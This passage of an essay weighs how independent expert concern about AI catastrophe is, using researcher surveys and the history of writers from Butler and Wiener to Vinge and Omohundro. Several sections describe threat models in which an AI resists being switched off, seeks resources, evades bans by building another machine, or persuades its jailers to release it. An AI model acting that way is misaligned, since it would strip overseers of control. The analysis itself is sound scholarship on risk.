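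The founders also chose which possibilities to compare. A reader of *Superintelligence* weighs fast against slow takeoffs and one dominant AI against several. The reader has to think of any possibility that Bostrom left out, whether it would make the future safer or more dangerous. Karnofsky's long search for objections was limited in the same way, since he could test only those that he or the people he consulted had thought of. Goldman mentions a version of this worry that feminist philosophers have emphasised, which is that when a discipline leaves out certain viewpoints, its researchers may never collect some relevant evidence or may fail to see why it matters.

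Counting the researchers who endorse an argument also misses people who checked it, rejected it and left for other work. Suppose an outsider sees the five endorsers in the blind-spot example and puts the argument's chance of being sound at 33%. The correct figure would be 21% if two others had rejected it and left, and under 2% if five had.

Sceptics with the same training may all miss the same strength in an argument. Some people also reject a claim because of who makes it, a case that Barnett's analysis covers too. If Chad dislikes Beth and always writes the opposite of her answer, his answers depend on hers as completely as if he had copied them. A commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* saw a risk that people in the AI safety community might react this way to the critic Gary Marcus, growing more confident that human-level AI is near because he says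 deep learning can't produce it.

### "Independent impressions"

Members of the rationalist and effective altruism communities have long known that they might be copying one another. To limit the damage, they distinguish an independent impression, which is based on the reasons a person has understood, from an all-things-considered view, which also takes account of what other people believe. Someone might say, "My own impression is a 5% chance of catastrophe, but people I respect say 30%, so all things considered I'd say 15%."

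People can prevent double-counting by reporting their own impression separately from the figure they reach after hearing other opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, a forum post that recommends giving a lot of weight to other people's opinions, admits that doing so can cause this problem. In its example, Beatrice thinks a claim is 40% likely, learns that Adam thinks it is 80% likely, and moves to 60%. Charlie's own impression is also 40%. He averages it with the 80% and 60% he hears from the others and arrives at 60%, but the average of the three original impressions is only 53%. Charlie has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times, and he will make the same mistake with everyone who reports an adjusted figure.

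The practice also guards against information cascades, which Coady discusses in his reply to Goldman. In a cascade, people decide one after another, and each can see what earlier people chose. Suppose an argument starts at even odds, an endorsement doubles the odds and a rejection halves them. Anna and Ben both examine the argument and endorse it, which brings the odds to 4 to 1. Cara examines it and privately thinks it fails. Taking everything into account, she should still put the odds at 2 to 1 in favour, so she endorses it too. Everyone after her is in the same position. A hundred endorsements may then rest on two people's judgement, although nobody has been irrational. If Cara also reports her own impression, the others learn that someone who examined the argument thought it failed.

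But an independent impression may not be independent in the sense the calculations require. In the discussion under *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, its author explains that people can and should form their impressions using arguments they have heard from others. By that definition, a hundred people persuaded by the same chapter of Bostrom can truthfully report a hundred independent impressions.

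One of the post's own examples of clear reporting shows how this can happen. The speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into "bio anchors", Ajeya Cotra's forecasting method. They give a median date of 2030 and openly say they don't know whether they accept all the method's assumptions. If the method leaves out something important, every forecast made with it will be wrong in the same direction, even if forecasters choose their own numbers. The practice keeps copied conclusions from being counted as independent agreement, but it doesn't remove the influence of shared concepts and methods.

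### Why not treat the argument like a proof?

The best case for checking an inherited argument for oneself comes from mathematics. When a mathematician publishes a proof, nobody minds if the people who check it are her former students. They don't need to find a different proof or to have thought of the problem themselves. If each step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, regardless of who taught them to read proofs.

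Independence matters less for mathematical proofs because a single check can be very reliable. Suppose a careful referee accepts 99% of correct proofs and one faulty proof in a thousand. A correct proof is then 990 times as likely to be accepted as a faulty one, so one acceptance would raise a 10% chance that a proof is correct to 99%. Four more checks would add little. Proof assistants, which are programs that verify every step of a formal proof, are even more reliable. People trust their results even though two runs of the same program on the same proof are completely dependent.

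Someone could argue that the same applies to AI risk. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so anyone can check it by imagining an intelligent agent with a strange goal. If the other premises were as easy to check, it would hardly matter that most of the people checking them had read the same book.

Some of the premises are much harder to check. Unlike a formal proof, an informal argument can leave assumptions unstated and change the meaning of a word between steps without anyone noticing. "Power" may mean having more options in one sentence and control over humanity a few sentences later. Many of the steps are also claims that something is likely, and readers have no agreed rule for deciding whether those claims are justified. An argument that one outcome is the most probable also depends on a list of the alternatives, and nobody can verify that the list is complete.

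Alexander Turner's theorem about power illustrates the difference. Any competent mathematician can check the proof, but no number of correct checks would help answer Thorstad's objection, which was about whether counting possible goals can show what goals a trained system would have.

Even mathematicians sometimes all miss the same mistake when they check a proof. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. Other mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake. (The theorem is true. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by a different and much longer argument.) If experts can miss a gap for eleven years in a short proof with exact definitions, readers should make more allowance for hidden flaws in a book-length argument about machines that did not yet exist.

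### What would make agreement more independent?

Barnett's test suggests asking, before commissioning any review, whether someone who knows the reviewers could predict their conclusions. If so, the review may improve the details but will add little to anyone's confidence.

In the blind-spot example, five endorsements bring the chance to 33%, and a sixth from a researcher with the same training raises it to 34%. If the sixth researcher instead has different training, is no more able than the others, and has blind spots unconnected with theirs, the endorsement raises the chance to 45%. Five such endorsements would raise it to 69%.

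People with suitable training could come from fields that the AI safety community has neglected. One commenter on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* listed several, including cognitive science, evolutionary psychology, electrical engineering, the history of technology and national security. An economist is more likely than a programmer to ask, as Hanson did, why one firm should get so far ahead of its rivals. The figures above depend on the newcomers having different blind spots. An outsider who spends a weekend reading *Superintelligence* and then answers questions written by its admirers may pick up much of the framing along with the argument. Outsiders also miss things that specialists would see, so their rejections of the argument need checking too.

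Reviewers should have different funders as well. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Money may have influenced the researchers, or companies may have chosen to fund more promising drugs. Either way, a reader who saw only the company-funded studies would have had too favourable a view of the drugs. Review organisers could also publish the names of everyone who starts a review, so that readers can see how many gave up or rejected the argument.

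Outside checking seems to be rare even for the field's technical results, which are much easier to test than the whole case for AI risk. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their own limitations. The sample is tiny, and the only person judging the papers was Navaie, who wants the field to adopt a code that includes independent verification. Still, he calculates that finding none in ten would be unlikely if more than about 28% of alignment papers had such citations.

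New evidence can raise the chance that the argument for AI risk is sound further than more readers can, because an AI system's behaviour doesn't depend on which books the researchers have read. Suppose the argument implies that a certain kind of training will often produce systems that resist correction. Suppose also that an experiment has a 60% chance of showing this if the argument is sound and a 15% chance if it isn't, whatever the flaw. A positive result is then four times as likely if the argument is sound, so it would raise the chance from 33%, the figure after the five endorsements, to 66%. That is far above the limit for any number of similarly trained readers.

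Researchers still choose which experiments to run and how to describe the results, so the old framing can influence both choices. Predictions written in advance make this harder. The dispute between Matthew Barnett and MIRI over GPT-4 is hard to settle partly because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as understanding human values. A useful prediction would name the system, the test and the result that would make its author less worried. It would be better still if a sceptic also signed it, agreeing that the opposite result would count against scepticism.

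## Do AI researchers outside the founding network share the concern?

In the blind-spot example, an endorsement from a researcher with different training added far more than another from the same school. Most AI researchers have different training. They publish on computer vision, translation or robotics, and only a small minority take a particular interest in AI risk. In the largest surveys, the typical respondent gives AI a small but far from negligible chance of ending human life or human control. But people close to the founding network ran most of those surveys, so the surveys need the same scrutiny as the opinions.

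### Thousands of AI authors

Katja Grace of AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, her team looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 to take part, and got 2,778 responses (15%). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The team asked all respondents about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They then asked each respondent one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random.

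| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, "e.g. human extinction" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances causing extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

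On the first question, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad effects at least a 5% chance, and 38% gave them at least a 10% chance. Many of the same people were also hopeful, since 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Other answers suggest that most respondents did not see AI as Yudkowsky or Bostrom did. Grace and her colleagues listed 11 worrying scenarios, and the spread of false information was the one that the largest share of respondents (86%) thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Neither of the two scenarios about AI systems with the wrong goals was in the top five. Respondents also judged how likely it was that some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits, and taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent thought less likely than not. And 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or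 almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

Just over half of the researchers called the alignment problem very important or among the most important problems in the field after reading a summary of it by Stuart Russell, who warns that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". But unlike the founders, they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

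### What does "prioritise AI safety" mean?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier survey, from September and October 2019, of researchers with papers at two top conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Among respondents, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority, compared with just under half in the 2016 AI Impacts survey, though wanting this does not necessarily mean fearing catastrophe.

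The 2016 survey defined safety as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI, and its examples included long-term existential risks. The 2019 survey instead defined it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. The new definition may have attracted more support, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. But it can't explain the whole rise, because Grace's team kept the old definition and still found 68% support in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

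Under either definition, someone could want more safety research because self-driving cars crash or hiring software discriminates. In the 2019 survey, researchers' top issues for the next ten years included bias in criminal justice, safe autonomous vehicles and data privacy. They rated aligning AI with human values as less important than the American public did. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers the forecasting half of the same survey, in which 373 people answered AI Impacts' question about long-run effects. Their median probability for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A large majority of researchers can therefore support more safety research even when their median estimate of catastrophe is low.

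### Concern without the vocabulary

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked more directly whether researchers know the founders' ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and 111 responded. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

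Almost four in five respondents (Field gives both 77% and 78%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, when at least 37% had.) Only 8% knew Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" well or fairly well.

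Most of these people may have got their concern somewhere else. The academics' answers support this, because they were less familiar with the terms than the whole sample but agreed almost exactly as strongly that researchers should be concerned. About half of all respondents also expected advanced AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the conclusion of instrumental convergence, a term most of the sample barely knew.

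But a person can pick up an idea without learning its technical name. Someone who hears a colleague explain that an AI might resist being switched off has encountered Bostrom's argument, even if the colleague doesn't mention him. Science fiction is another possible source. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that AI will try to eliminate humans "like many movies".

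The agreement is also weaker than it looks. "Catastrophic risks" could include engineered viruses or autonomous weapons, and 43% of respondents thought the catastrophic risks of advanced AI were generally overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. They apparently thought the subject deserved attention but that people were already too alarmed about it.

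### Do people worry because they know the arguments?

Field also found that the least concerned respondents were the least familiar with the safety concepts. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among the other respondents, 41% agreed. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

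Learning about the concepts may make people worry, but worried people may also be more likely to look them up, and a survey taken at one moment isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. The link is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

The ten or so safety researchers in the sample might account for most of that correlation. Asked on a five-point scale whether the risks are overstated, they disagreed more strongly than everyone else, by about 1.7 points. Suppose they also scored two points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. The gap between the two groups would then give a correlation of roughly −0.19, even if familiarity and opinion were unrelated within each group. Both familiarity figures are guesses,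 but people who chose careers in AI safety are likely to know its terms and fear the risks.

Field's survey included a small experiment on whether reading warnings about AI changes opinions. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, and the differences were not statistically significant. But only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

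A long conversation may be more persuasive than a short text. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment, according to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers then said whether each seemed valid.

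Gates (2022) reports in *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* that people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were slightly more likely to accept both arguments. Five or six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. About half said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it led them to do something new in their work. This is some evidence for learning, but Gates had no comparison group and did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved, and some respondents may have wanted to be kind to the interviewer.

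Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index, a measure of how much a scientist publishes and how often others cite that work. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept the arguments. Both results are evidence against the idea that the arguments appeal only to people who know little about machine learning, although Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests.

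The interviews also show how researchers can pick up the founders' arguments without reading their books. A researcher who accepted both arguments in 2022 could have told Field two years later that catastrophic risks matter, without recognising any of the terms on the list.

### Who ran the surveys?

The founding network has been involved in these surveys since Bostrom and Vincent Müller polled AI experts in 2012 and 2013. In the invitation letter, they told the experts that the results would be used in *Superintelligence*. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter.

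The later surveys have similar connections. In the journal version of the 2023 AI Impacts study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as funders, and thank Jaan Tallinn, Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, among many others. Three of the six people who wrote up the 2019 survey worked at FHI, and an Open Philanthropy grant paid for part of it. Field took the definition of human-level AI from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, and based the statements about risk on 42 of Gates's interviews. So Field's respondents were reacting to objections that other researchers had raised after hearing the founders' arguments from Gates.

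In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace replies to the charge that the surveys are biased to please funders. She says that money for this work has been easy to find, and that much of it went on paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. This is a good answer to the suspicion that her team slanted the results, especially as they have published the questions and the anonymised data. But funders can still affect what researchers get asked about. A donor worried about extinction will tend to pay for surveys about it, and repeated headlines about the results can make the subject seem more central to the profession than it is.

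Grace and colleagues compare the results of their AI Impacts survey with two polls by other teams. In 2022, 36% of 327 computational linguists agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up and 17% were pessimistic. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but in both polls a substantial minority were worried and a majority were not, which is roughly what Grace and colleagues found.

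### How much did the wording matter?

Several critics object to AI Impacts' survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist whom Karnofsky's team interviewed in 2014, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen.

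Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question on long-run effects, but not to the three extinction questions, which mention only "future AI advances" or "future advanced AI systems". Those three also measure unusually directly how much the founders' framing adds to the estimates. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so it can't be more probable. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave higher estimates, with a median of 10% instead of 5% and a mean of 19.4% instead of 16.2%. The gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same gap appeared in 2022.

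Describing the founders' mechanism seems to have raised the average estimated probability of catastrophe by about three percentage points. The average was already around 16%, so this particular framing did not create the concern.

Other changes of wording mattered more. Respondents put a 50% chance on machines beating people at every *task* by 2047, but the date for every *occupation* was 2116. In a study of existential risk by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave answers almost a million times lower after seeing examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that AI researchers are more used to numbers, and that those who had thought most about the subject gave higher estimates. But worried people are more likely to have thought about it a lot, so that pattern is weak evidence that further thought wouldn't change other researchers' estimates.

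### Who didn't answer?

Only 15% of the people contacted responded, and 58% of those who did gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The true share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 9%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to about 94%, if they all agreed. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors six parts in pictures* suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the email.

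AI Impacts has fairly good evidence against a large bias of this kind. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with various combinations of the Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts logos, and with no logos. Response rates hardly changed, though she says this was not a careful experiment. Her best evidence comes from people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have answered because they feared such machines, and their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%.

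The choice of conferences is harder to defend. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the team had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. Researchers at those conferences might have given lower estimates of extinction risk and more weight to present harms, so the results represent technical AI researchers better than they represent everyone who studies AI.

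### Did the press get there first?

The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in October 2023, and answers to the extinction questions hardly changed. By then, respondents had seen a year of publicity about ChatGPT and two open letters about the dangers of AI, so their estimates should have risen if news coverage was driving them. This doesn't rule out earlier exposure to the founding writers' ideas, because even the 2016 survey came two years after *Superintelligence*.

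A newer survey suggests that opinion has since moved. More than half of the AI researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to a November article, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, when Grace's team asked which pace of progress would make people most optimistic, 35% chose a slower one and 38% a faster one. The questions differed, and AI became much more capable between the two surveys.

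In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His post got 24 million views and, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), soon dominated headlines and cable news. Paul Christiano, who once advised Open Philanthropy, then said that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). A vision researcher who became worried after reading the news that week could therefore have got the idea from the founding network without knowing it.

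### How much can the founding network explain?

Committed readers of the founders can account for only a small part of the concern in the 2023 survey. In that survey, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, but only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if that entire 10% were among the concerned, the other 28 or so percentage points must have come from people with less interest in the subject.

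The network's indirect influence could be much larger, but nobody has measured it. Such influence is most plausible for the belief that an AI with the wrong goals would resist control, which the founders developed in detail and people like Gates passed on. It is much less plausible for worries about false information, surveillance and unreliable software, which are more common in the profession and which a researcher can hold while thinking Bostrom was wrong.

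The 5% median is difficult to attribute to anyone. People who had barely thought about the subject gave the same figure as everyone else, so many of them probably made it up on the spot. These answers are in one sense independent of the founders, but they didn't come from examining the argument, so they support it no more than copied endorsements do.

The surveys are better evidence against Karnofsky's old assumption that AI experts had strong unstated reasons for dismissing the risk. If most experts had such reasons, few would put the chance of something like extinction at 5% or more. A future survey could estimate how many reached that view without the founders' influence. It could ask people, before they read any scenarios, to describe in their own words how AI might cause a catastrophe, and then to say where they first came across the idea.

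## Did anyone reach the same worry without these writers?

The surveys did not ask AI researchers where they first came across the idea that machines could escape human control, but published writing shows that the idea is much older than the founding network. Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule over people, and several well-known scientists made similar predictions before Yudkowsky started his institute. To count as a separate line of support for AI risk concern, an outside writer's case should pass three tests:

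1. No contact: the writer reached the worry before the founding network existed, or without dealing with it.
2. Own reasons: the writer had an argument for the worry and was not just passing on someone else's.
3. Separate ancestors: the writer did not learn the idea from people who also influenced Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Two people reached the worry independently only if they didn't get it from the same source. Even if they have never met, both may have read the mathematician I. J. Good, and both will then repeat any mistake he made. Good himself doesn't count as a second source if later writers took the idea from him, because the worry still rests on a single judgement, made earlier than it seemed.

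| Writer | No contact | Own reasons | Separate ancestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler, 1863 | Yes | Yes | No, an ancestor himself |
| Alan Turing, 1951 | Yes | Mostly | No, cited Butler and worked with Good |
| Norbert Wiener, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| I. J. Good, 1965 | Yes | Yes | No, an ancestor himself |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Yes | Yes, but he was hopeful | No, an ancestor himself |
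| Vernor Vinge, 1993 | Yes | Partly | No, built on Good and Moravec |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Yes | Partly | No, drew on Moravec and Drexler |
| Hugo de Garis, from 1990 | Yes, at first | Yes | Doubtful |

### Butler, Turing and Wiener

Butler was a young sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch newspaper The Press, four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He argued that machines were evolving, shaped by their usefulness to people as animals are shaped by natural selection. He thought people were giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humanity. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would need us to repair them and build new ones. He still called for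 every machine to be destroyed, and said that if this was already impossible, our servitude had begun.

It is hard to tell how seriously he meant the letter. Two years later he told the same newspaper's readers that machines were extensions of the human body. But the letter describes a gradual loss of control through dependence on machines, with no badly chosen goal and no sudden takeover, which is closer to Christiano's and Grace's slow version of the danger than to *Superintelligence*.

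Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science, gave different reasons in a 1951 talk. He said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so he expected them to overtake people and at some stage to "take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel into which Butler had worked his letter. Turing also knew Good, the next writer in the line, who was chief statistician in his wartime code-breaking team, according to a passage from *Superintelligence* on the reading site Bookmate.

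Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came nearest of the early writers to the modern alignment problem. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began with a program that learned to play draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the man who wrote it, using tactics he had not foreseen. Wiener inferred that people might be able to understand such a machine in principle, but not in time to stop it.

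Wiener then asked what a fast machine would do with a slightly wrong instruction. An army might train a machine on war games to decide when to fire its missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine could win by those rules and still destroy the country. A machine set to maximise a bottle factory's production could bankrupt the owner by making bottles that can't be sold. Wiener advised that if we can't interfere once a machine has started, we should be quite sure that the purpose put into it is the one we really desire.

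Wiener's argument lacked several premises of later AI risk arguments. He argued that people might not know when to switch a machine off, but not that the machine would resist. He also thought that the brain would long remain better than any machine at some level of reasoning.

Wiener did mention Butler's "catastrophe", but his argument about purposes grew out of his own work on feedback. That argument may have had little direct effect on the founders. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, Jonah Sinick pointed out its similarity to Yudkowsky's thinking only in 2013. If Yudkowsky worked the problem out without reading Wiener, their agreement is independent support for the worry. Still, their illustrations suggest some shared sources. Wiener used the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie of the *Arabian Nights* and *The Monkey's Paw*, a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation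 for their son's death. Yudkowsky's genie and Soares's flooding broom come from the same stock of tales about wishes.

### Good, Vinge and the futurists

Good, who is famous for the idea of an intelligence explosion, wanted one in 1965. He opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by writing that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He gave the problem of control half a sentence, which set the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and added that it was curious how seldom people made this point outside science fiction. flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage, along with Good's note that the paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963.

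Good became more pessimistic. The writer James Barrat described autobiographical notes from 1998 in which Good suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", because competition between countries would make a takeover by machines impossible to prevent. He wrote this before Yudkowsky's institute existed, so the founders can't have persuaded him. But he was revising an argument that they had already inherited from him.

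Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, turned Good's half-sentence into a warning. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also imagined the researchers' surprise when it woke up, since they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

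Vinge's best argument was that a machine that thinks much faster than people could talk its way out of confinement. If you were locked in your house and could reach the outside world only through jailers who thought a million times more slowly than you, then over years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. Yudkowsky's AI-box games tested the same idea nine years later. Vinge also doubted that builders could write safe rules into the machine, because strict rules would make it less capable and competitors would then build unrestricted machines.

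He was much vaguer about why a superhuman machine would harm anyone. He listed human extinction as one possibility and relied mostly on analogies with how people treat animals. He credited Good, von Neumann, Drexler and the roboticist Hans Moravec, all of whom Yudkowsky or Bostrom also drew on, so he was almost certain to agree with those two.

Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that machines would have human-level intelligence within fifty years, but he did not fear them. Ten years later, in *Robot*, he described them as children who would learn our skills and share our goals and values. His predictions support only the claim that such machines are possible.

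Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in Wired in April 2000, three months before Yudkowsky's institute opened. He feared robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves, so that one mistake or one malicious person could do unlimited damage. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research. Joy wrote that a conversation with Ray Kurzweil had prompted his worry, and he quoted Moravec and discussed Drexler at length. He had no contact with the institute, but he had read some of the same writers as Yudkowsky.

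The computer scientist Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains, expected a different disaster: a war between people who want to create godlike machines, which he called "artilects", and people determined to stop them. He thought it could kill billions. Humans would do most of the killing, possibly before any superintelligence existed. De Garis seems to have developed this idea himself, though he used "the Ultra Intelligent Machine", nearly Good's term, in the title of a 1990 article.

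Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, is mentioned much less often but may be the best candidate for a fully separate line. He discussed dangerous AI in *Catastrophe* (2004), and MIRI wrote in 2013 that his analysis appeared to be intellectually independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. *Timeline of AI safety* gives MIRI's description of the main difference, which is that Posner worried that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from "a dumber species". Yudkowsky had spent much of 2001 arguing against almost the same idea of a rebellious robot. Posner, the one author MIRI itself identified as independent, therefore supported MIRI's conclusion with a reason that Yudkowsky, its founder, rejected.

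### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro had the kind of academic background that the early MIRI lacked. According to IEET's *Singularity 1 on 1*, he held a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and had been a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

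In a ten-minute talk at a Memphis conference in March 2008, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk*, he explained the argument using the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. He argued that any system with a goal has a special interest in changing itself, because one improvement to its own code helps it for the rest of its existence. A bad change lasts just as long, so the system will first want to understand itself and be clear about its goals.

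The next step comes from economics. In the 1940s John von Neumann helped to prove that an agent with consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising a single measure of value, its expected utility. Omohundro's example of an inconsistent agent is a person who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. If this person will pay $100 for each move to a preferred city, three moves bring them back to where they started, $300 poorer. Markets and evolution weed out mistakes like this only when a rival is already exploiting them. Omohundro argued that a machine that can inspect its own design would look for all such weaknesses in advance and remove them, and so would behave more and more like the rational agent of economic theory.

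The dangerous behaviour then follows quickly, by reasoning Bostrom later set out for agents in general. The robot will protect its goal, try to stop anyone from unplugging it, and want more computers, energy and matter, with no built-in concern for whoever has them now. Omohundro compared it to a sociopath obsessed with chess. He thought that forbidding it to alter itself wouldn't help much, because it would look for ways around the ban, such as building a second machine to do the forbidden work.

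Omohundro clearly had his own reasons, but his contact with these writers means he doesn't count as an independent case. He was on the Singularity Institute's advisory board by the autumn of 2007, before the paper came out, and had spoken to about 1,000 people at its conference that September (Omohundro 2007, *The Singularity Summit 2007*). A few weeks later he gave a talk on the subject at Stanford, which Yudkowsky added to the events site Upcoming.

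Some of the contact affected the argument. Omohundro thanked Carl Shulman for comments that led to additions to the paper, and credited him with one of three exceptions to the rule that an AI will preserve its goals. In that exception, an agent might deliberately acquire a desire for revenge, and show it to others, to deter attacks. Shulman had been the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's AI-box games in 2005.

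Omohundro's argument draws partly on work from outside the network. Von Neumann's economics did not come from Butler or Vinge, and anyone can check the theorem. But applying it to a machine that rewrites itself was already the institute's main subject. Bostrom took instrumental convergence largely from Omohundro, so the two can't be counted as separate discoverers of it. Omohundro is better described as a well-qualified contributor who brought a new argument into the network.

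His argument also depends on the premise that has held up worst, that an AI would be an explicit maximiser. Katja Grace has questioned whether an agent would succeed in repairing its own preferences, and her doubts apply directly to his argument. Not every AI researcher of the time accepted his conclusion. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that ethics is an "attractor" for intelligent behaviour, so very capable systems would tend to become more ethical.

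### Russell's question and the network's answer

Stuart Russell's interest in the subject began when he read David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, soon after moving to Berkeley. In one scene a young scholar asks a panel of famous literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, and none of them has thought about it. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* (2019) that he saw he could put much the same question, "What if you succeed?", to the leaders of AI.

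Russell and Peter Norvig used a version of this question as the title of the last section of their 1995 textbook, five years before Yudkowsky's institute was founded. The section mentioned good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. By 2013 Russell was convinced that the question might be the most important one facing humanity. That November, months before *Superintelligence* was published, he tried out his ideas in a talk at a south London art gallery.

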